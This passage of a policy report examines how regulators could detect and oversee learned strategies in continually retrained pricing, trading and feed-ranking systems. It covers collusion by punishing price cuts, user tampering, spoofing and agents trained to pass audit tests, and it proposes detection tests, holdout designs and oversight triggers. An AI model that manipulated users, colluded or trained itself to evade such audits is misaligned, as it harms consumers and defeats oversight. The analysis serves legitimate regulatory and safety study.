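New York also requires shops to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. This could help people notice personalised pricing, but the notice would be the same whether the algorithm followed a simple rule or had learned which customers never compare prices.

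Laws on feeds are blunter. A 2024 California law bars platforms from giving children an "addictive feed" (roughly, one that ranks posts using information about the user) without a parent's consent. A federal appeals court declined to block most of the law in September 2025. From January 2027, platforms must also take steps to establish users' ages. New York passed a similar law in 2024, which takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules.

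Neither law requires anyone to examine what the ranker has learned. That examination is unnecessary because a chronological feed has no ranking model that could learn to influence a child. But the laws treat a harmless click predictor and a long-horizon planner the same way, and they give adults no protection.

### Approving future updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed rules for repeated updates. Software that helps diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, and a significant change to a device normally needs a new submission. Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers ask the FDA to approve a range of future updates together with the original product.

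The FDA calls this a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts according to the agency's guidance. The first describes the planned modifications, such as retraining a tumour detector on scans from new hospitals. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, and the performance each version must reach. The third assesses the benefits and risks, including how one change might affect another. The manufacturer can then release updates that follow the plan without asking the FDA again. A version that fails its tests stays out of use, and a change beyond the plan may need a new submission.

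The EU's advance declarations work on the same principle but get less scrutiny. For most listed uses, the company that writes the declaration also decides whether it is good enough, whereas the FDA reviews the company's plan before the first update.

Such a plan for a feed might allow daily retraining on the last 90 days of data but require approval for a new objective or a longer horizon. Reviewers would then examine the changes most likely to reward influence, without having to study 365 versions a year.

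The performance tests would transfer less well to feeds. A tumour detector can be checked against a fixed set of scans because the prediction doesn't change the tumour. A feed has no equivalent test, since people's clicks depend partly on what it has shown them. A ranker that had made its users more predictable would score better on fresh data and pass. The FDA's method controls known kinds of change very well, but it relies on a measure of success that the system can't influence.

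### Is sector law enough?

There is a good argument that existing sector laws are enough. They address the harms people care about, such as manipulated markets, unfair pay and harmed children, whatever the cause. A regulator that can show that orders misled the market doesn't have to prove that a neural network planned it. Sector regulators also know their industries, and several can already demand data or inspect systems. No study described in earlier sections has established a learned strategy in a production system, so a new law against such strategies would target something nobody has yet found.

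Requiring a review of every update would also be excessive. A company that retrains its system nightly would need 365 assessments a year, and nearly all of them would show only that the system had adjusted to changing tastes.

The argument is convincing where the harm is visible and already illegal, as with spoofing, where the misleading orders are in the exchange's records. It is weaker for influence on users or workers, which may be too gradual to notice without a deliberate comparison. Sector law then relies on the company to check for harm, and most of these rules let the company decide what to check for. Annual reviews don't solve this if each one compares the current system only with last year's.

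The gap in these laws is clearest for ordinary retail prices. Suppose two petrol stations use separately built pricing software, and both programs learn to keep prices three cents a litre higher. Pricing petrol isn't a high-risk use under the AI Act, the stations aren't online platforms, and petrol at the pump isn't a security. Without an agreement or coordination, the stations usually wouldn't be breaking competition law either, even if an investigator could prove exactly what the software had learned. Germany is a partial exception. Since November 2023, its competition authority has been able to impose remedies if a formal inquiry finds that competition in a market is seriously and persistently failing, without having to prove that any company broke the law.

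## How could a learned strategy be detected, and what should trigger oversight?

No single test could prove that a production system has learned a strategy, but a company could come close to proof by combining several. Outsiders can do much less because the most informative tests require saved versions of the model or control over what people see. Regulators would therefore have to decide which companies must run these tests. Training compute, the usual trigger for oversight, is a poor guide because the simulated systems that learned the clearest strategies used almost none.

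### Five tests and their weaknesses

| Test | What it can detect | Access it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running holdout group | Slow effects on users | Control of the live feed | The old model goes stale, and both groups share the same writers |
| Frozen and updated models on the same inputs | Gradual change in what a system chooses | Saved versions and stored requests | It doesn't show why the choices changed or how they affect people |
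| Forced deviation | Punishment of rivals | Control of one seller or trader, or copies of the software | Ordinary competition can look like punishment |
| Simulated users | Whether a system exploits people it can change | The model, and ideally the training code | The result depends on how the simulated users behave |
| Test accounts | What a feed shows in response to a given pattern of behaviour | None from the company | Scripts have no opinions to change, and the cause stays hidden |

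Comparing versions is the cheapest of these. A company could store 100,000 requests from January, along with the posts available for each, and record which post each later version ranks first. Each later version has to be compared with the original, as with the hiring model described earlier. If each nightly update changed the top post for a random 0.1% of requests, and no choice changed back, after a year about 31% of the choices would differ from January's.

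Most of that change could reflect new tastes. Requests designed to test for a suspected strategy would be more informative. For a ride dispatcher, the company could give successive versions of the model the same poor rides and two drivers who differ only in how often they have refused work, then check whether later versions increasingly assign those rides to the driver who refuses less.

Stored requests don't include users' reactions, but simulated users can provide them. Following Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering, a tester could train a recommender twice, once on simulated people whose tastes change in response to what they see and once on simulated people whose tastes never change. If only the first version spends weeks showing posts that people rarely click, it has probably learned to exploit the way their tastes change. This test shows what the training method can learn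 from simulated people, but a production model has learned from real ones. Simulations can also be inaccurate. Carroll and colleagues' model of users overestimated the score of their worst recommender, putting it at more than twice the true value.

A petrol chain could repeat Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut in a real market by lowering prices at randomly chosen stations for a day and recording rivals' prices over the next two weeks. Suppose one station cuts its price by 3 cents, and its rival would earn $400 a day by matching the cut or $300 by going 3 cents lower still. A rival that goes lower gives up $100 a day. If both prices then climb back to the old level, the rival's deeper cut looks like punishment. However, an investigator would need good estimates of the rival's costs and demand to calculate those two profit figures. Without those estimates, the same cut could look like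 ordinary competition.

A regulator with access to the software could instead run copies against each other for thousands of rounds. The same test would work for a trading agent, with an unusually large order replacing the price cut. But these algorithms learn to respond to a particular rival, and in Calvano and colleagues' simulation most of the extra profit disappeared when the rival changed. A copy that looks harmless in the laboratory could therefore still collude in its own market. Forcing a deviation also wouldn't reveal high profits that don't depend on punishment, such as those from over-pruning in Dou and colleagues' noisy market.

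Auditors can use test accounts to look for a learned strategy without the company's cooperation. For example, an auditor might run 1,000 accounts that click only on chess videos. An ordinary click predictor would try a few other topics and soon stop showing them. If the feed kept showing these accounts political videos for months, click prediction alone would probably not explain it. The cause could be a learned strategy, but a staff decision to promote politics would look the same from outside.

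### A year with a frozen feed

A holdout group is the best way to find slow influence on users, but simply comparing its clicks with other users' clicks is misleading. Suppose a platform with 100 million users picks 1 million at random on 1 January and keeps them on that day's model for a year, while everyone else gets the production system, which retrains daily. In December the production users click on 11.5 posts a day and the holdout users on 10.0.

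That gap doesn't yet suggest influence, because the holdout users' model has gone stale. To separate the model's effect from the users', the company could spend a week swapping the models for half of the holdout group and for an equal number of production users. These results are invented:

| Clicks per day | Shown the frozen model | Shown the updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Users who spent the year with the frozen model | 10.0 | 10.8 |
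| Users who spent the year with the updated model | 10.3 | 11.5 |

Among people who had never used the updated model, it gets 0.8 more clicks than the frozen one, so about half of the original gap of 1.5 comes from better prediction. People who spent the year with the updated model click 0.3 more even when they see the frozen one. The remaining 0.4 comes from the updated model suiting its own users better than it suits other people, since it gains 1.2 clicks from them instead of 0.8.

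This 0.4 is the most suspicious part. The updated model may have changed its users to fit its recommendations, but it may also just predict their reactions better, because it has a year of their reactions to posts like the ones it chooses. The 0.3 is ambiguous in a similar way, because the frozen model also uses each person's recent history.

The company could settle this by filling a few slots in everyone's feed with posts drawn at random from the same pool, so that neither model affects what people see there. If production users click on 3.0% of the random political posts and holdout users on 2.5%, their tastes or habits differ. Because the company assigned the groups at random, the year's feed must have caused the difference. Repeating the measurement every three months would show whether the effect is growing or levelling off.

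The groups are easily large enough. With an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, the smallest difference an experiment can detect is about

2.8 × SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where SD is the standard deviation and *n₁* and *n₂* are the sizes of the groups. For 1 million people against 99 million, this comes to 0.003 SD. Opinions are harder to measure, because few people answer surveys. With 10,000 answers from each group, the limit rises to 0.04 SD, which is still a third of the shift in opinion that Gauthier and colleagues found on X.

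Even a clear difference on the random posts could be due to changes by the company's staff, who will have adjusted the ranking weights and added features during the year. To rule this out, the company needs a third group, whose model retrains every day but keeps January's code and objective. If that group also drifts away from the holdout group, retraining is responsible.

This third group's model could train on everyone's clicks, but it would then learn from people whom the production system has already influenced. If it trains only on the group's own 1 million users, it has a hundredth of the data and may never find a strategy that the full system could find.

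Several other confounders would remain:

- **New posts.** A model built on embedding tables has no learned numbers for posts published after January. The company would have to keep updating that part of the "frozen" model, mostly with production users' clicks.
- **Departures.** Suppose 10% of the holdout group are light users who click once a day and the rest click 11 times, for an average of 10. If the stale feed drives away all the light users, the average rises to 11 although nobody has changed. Counting departed users as zero corrects the clicks, but nobody can count their opinions that way.
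- **Shared writers and past use.** As in the feed experiments described earlier, both groups read posts by the same writers and had used the feed for years beforehand, so the comparison misses some of the influence.

Influence alone would not amount to a strategy, however. To check whether the production ranker gives up immediate clicks to gain more later, the company could train a separate model on the same data to predict only immediate clicks, then count how often the ranker passes over the post that this model rates highest. A ranker may do so for ordinary reasons, such as variety or safety rules. The pattern would be suspicious if the ranker lost clicks mainly on people who later clicked enough to make up the loss, for example two fewer clicks in March and five more by June.

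For the strongest confirmation, the company could remove the incentive for the strategy by retraining the model without counting later rewards and no longer choosing between versions by their long-term results. A learned strategy should then fade. Calvano and colleagues saw this when they reduced the weight their pricing algorithms gave to future profit.

### The argument over training compute

Developers can easily estimate compute in advance, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, gives other reasons to use it as a trigger. Compute also rises with performance, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies, because large training runs cost millions of dollars. The article also cites surprising jumps in ability as a reason to look closely at large models. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until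 training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are partly an artefact of scoring answers as either right or wrong.

Even supporters of compute thresholds want them used only as a first filter. The article recommends using compute to pick out models for further scrutiny, as do Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). In the draft of California's 2025 report on frontier AI, the working group preferred combining compute with other measures to using thresholds based on the developer. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, agreed and suggested pairing compute with capability tests, which track risk more closely but are harder to define and measure.

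Critics put more emphasis on the weak link between compute and risk. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) accepts compute thresholds as a useful first screen but argues that they aren't enough on their own. It summarises computer scientist Sara Hooker's argument that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Ansari adds that a model can make up for less training by using more compute when someone runs it, such as by reasoning for longer or trying many answers. An ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might then need only 10^24.

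Better algorithms also make any fixed compute threshold less effective over time. The Institute's article cites research finding that algorithmic improvements are equivalent to doubling compute about every nine months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years.

Both sides of this debate are arguing about general-purpose models, so their arguments mostly don't apply to the systems in earlier sections. Arnold and Bernardo write that bigger models are usually more capable, with "some exceptions amongst specialized models". Pricing and trading algorithms are such exceptions. Arnold and Bernardo also argue that different risks, such as algorithmic discrimination and cybersecurity, call for different criteria. On that reasoning, a compute threshold could be right for language models and still be the wrong way to choose which pricing programs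 to inspect.

### Five triggers applied to three systems

Consider three systems: Meta's advertising model GEM, a small pricing program that a software vendor supplies to petrol stations, and a trading agent that a small hedge fund trains on its own trades. Suppose the pricing program and the trading agent have both learned to collude, as similar algorithms did in simulations. The thresholds below are illustrative, and some come from current laws.

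| Trigger | GEM | Pricing program | Trading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Probably | No | No |
| Passes the three tests for a strategic capability | Its training doesn't reward it | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's revenue above $500 million | Yes | No | No |
| More than 45 million people affected | Yes | Unlikely | Hard to count |
| 20% of test decisions changed since the last review | Probably, in time | Only while it is learning | Probably, and often |

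Of the three systems, a compute-based trigger would select only the one whose training doesn't reward strategy. A trigger based on developer size would select the same system, but the argument for it is stronger than this example suggests. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large AI developers as entities instead of regulating individual models. Continual retraining strengthens their case, because a feed ranker may go through thousands of versions in a few years while the company stays the same. A company-wide duty would also cover the live tests and staff decisions that select between versions.

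Arnold and Bernardo object that the distinctive risks of advanced models come from the models themselves, whose creators vary considerably. This objection is stronger for pricing, because a vendor with 50 employees could raise prices at thousands of stations, and a rule for large developers would miss it.

Capability is the only trigger that picks out the right systems, but it is partly circular, because a regulator would have to test every system to find out which ones need testing. An easier first step would be to ask each company whether training, or the way it chooses between versions, rewards results that depend on how people or rivals react later. Engineers could answer from the design documents. Most operators of large feeds would have to answer yes, because they choose between versions by measures such as time spent in the app, so the question would rule out a larger share of pricing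 and trading systems than of feeds.

The number of people affected tracks potential harm better than compute does. The draft California report's concern with what developers can measure in advance matters less here, because these systems have been running for years. It is harder to decide whom to count. If 2,000 stations use the pricing program and each has 3,000 regular customers, the vendor affects 6 million people, while each station affects only 3,000. Counting by vendor makes more sense, because one update can change prices at every station. A trading agent may have no customers, although its orders slightly change what pension funds pay, so its share of trading in a given market would be a better measure.

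A trigger based on accumulated change addresses capability creep most directly. If nightly updates each changed 0.1% of the test decisions, as in the earlier example, the 20% limit would trigger a review after 223 nights. Existing rules on substantial modification and pre-approved change plans already use this kind of baseline, but they have no standard way to measure how far a system has moved from it.

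This trigger has two weaknesses. A model that closely tracks changing fashions will change a great deal without learning any strategy. And two pricing programs that have settled into collusion stop changing, so a regulator who first reviewed them at that stage might never have reason to review them again. The trigger therefore depends on a thorough first review.

These weaknesses suggest using the triggers for different purposes. Reach or market share could determine which companies must save old versions and records, accumulated change when someone reviews them, and test results whether anything needs fixing. Compute would still be a useful trigger for general-purpose models.

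### Would the superintelligence bill reach narrow systems?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, combines compute and capability triggers. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress. It would probably cover some narrow systems, although its sponsors are concerned about very different dangers.

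The ban on superintelligence itself would not cover GEM. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. GEM may predict clicks far better than any person could, but predicting clicks is only one task.

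The bill's pause on advanced AI is broader. The sponsors' longer summary defines advanced systems as those trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). GEM would probably meet that definition, even though EU and Californian law exclude it because it is not general enough. Meta trains GEM continuously, so a pause on development would presumably stop its updates and leave an ageing model in use until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote its rules.

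The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece opposing the bill, quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and having any one of them makes a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to break into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

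Some of these traits, read literally, cover very small programs. A trading algorithm that learns to spoof deceives human traders. A Q-learning pricing program arguably modifies its own functions when it updates its table after every sale, though the table has only a few thousand entries. YouTube's use of language-model agents to redesign its video ranking fits more naturally because it automates some AI research and changes how the ranker works.

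The outcome depends on how the list relates to the words "could lead to". If every listed trait counts automatically, the spoofing algorithm is illegal. If a trait counts only when it could lead to superintelligence in that system, the spoofing algorithm and the pricing table are both legal, because neither could lead to it. The second reading seems more sensible, and it fits Casar's statement, reported by Roll Call, that the bill would not pause all AI systems. But the penalties include up to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a cautious company might not want to rely on that reading.

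Neither reading would do much about the conduct described in earlier sections. Two pricing programs that keep petrol expensive by punishing price cuts don't deceive anyone, and a feed can change people's tastes by showing them only true posts.

### Cost, secrecy and over-inclusion

Companies would object first to losing clicks. In the example above, the holdout users clicked 13% less than everyone else, so keeping 1% of users on the old model would lose about 0.13% of all clicks. Even a loss that small may matter to a company, since Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in time spent as significant. The best reply is that the holdout group could be much smaller. With a 0.1% holdout, the loss falls to 0.013%, and the smallest detectable difference rises only from 0.003 to 0.009 SD. Testing pricing software could be cheaper still, because a vendor can run copies of a small program against each other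 on an ordinary computer.

Secrecy is a more serious problem for trading firms, whose profits can disappear if rivals learn their methods. An inspector could run forced-deviation tests on the firm's own machines and take away only the results, since the tests measure the agent's behavior and don't require publishing its parameters. The inspector would also have to keep the test cases secret, or firms could train their agents to pass them. Feeds also raise a privacy problem. A platform that surveys its users' politics to check whether its feed influences them acquires the data it would need to influence them better, so an outside research group should hold the answers and give the company only group averages.

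The objection that oversight would cover too many systems is the hardest to answer in general, because almost every commercial model is retrained and very few have any chance of learning a strategy. Arnold and Bernardo list several ways to narrow a law besides raising its threshold, including exemptions for small businesses, lighter duties for some developers, and a process for releasing a model from its obligations if it hasn't materially added to a risk after months of use.

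Two of these exemptions would work badly here. A small-business exemption would cover the petrol-software vendor, which may be the developer most worth checking. Exempting a system after a few months without incident would also be risky, because margins at the German stations took about a year to start rising. A regulator could still grant such exemptions if they ended automatically once the system had changed by a set amount. A weekly stock-ordering model that never drifts far from its reviewed version would then stay exempt indefinitely, while a pricing program that was still learning would lose its exemption.
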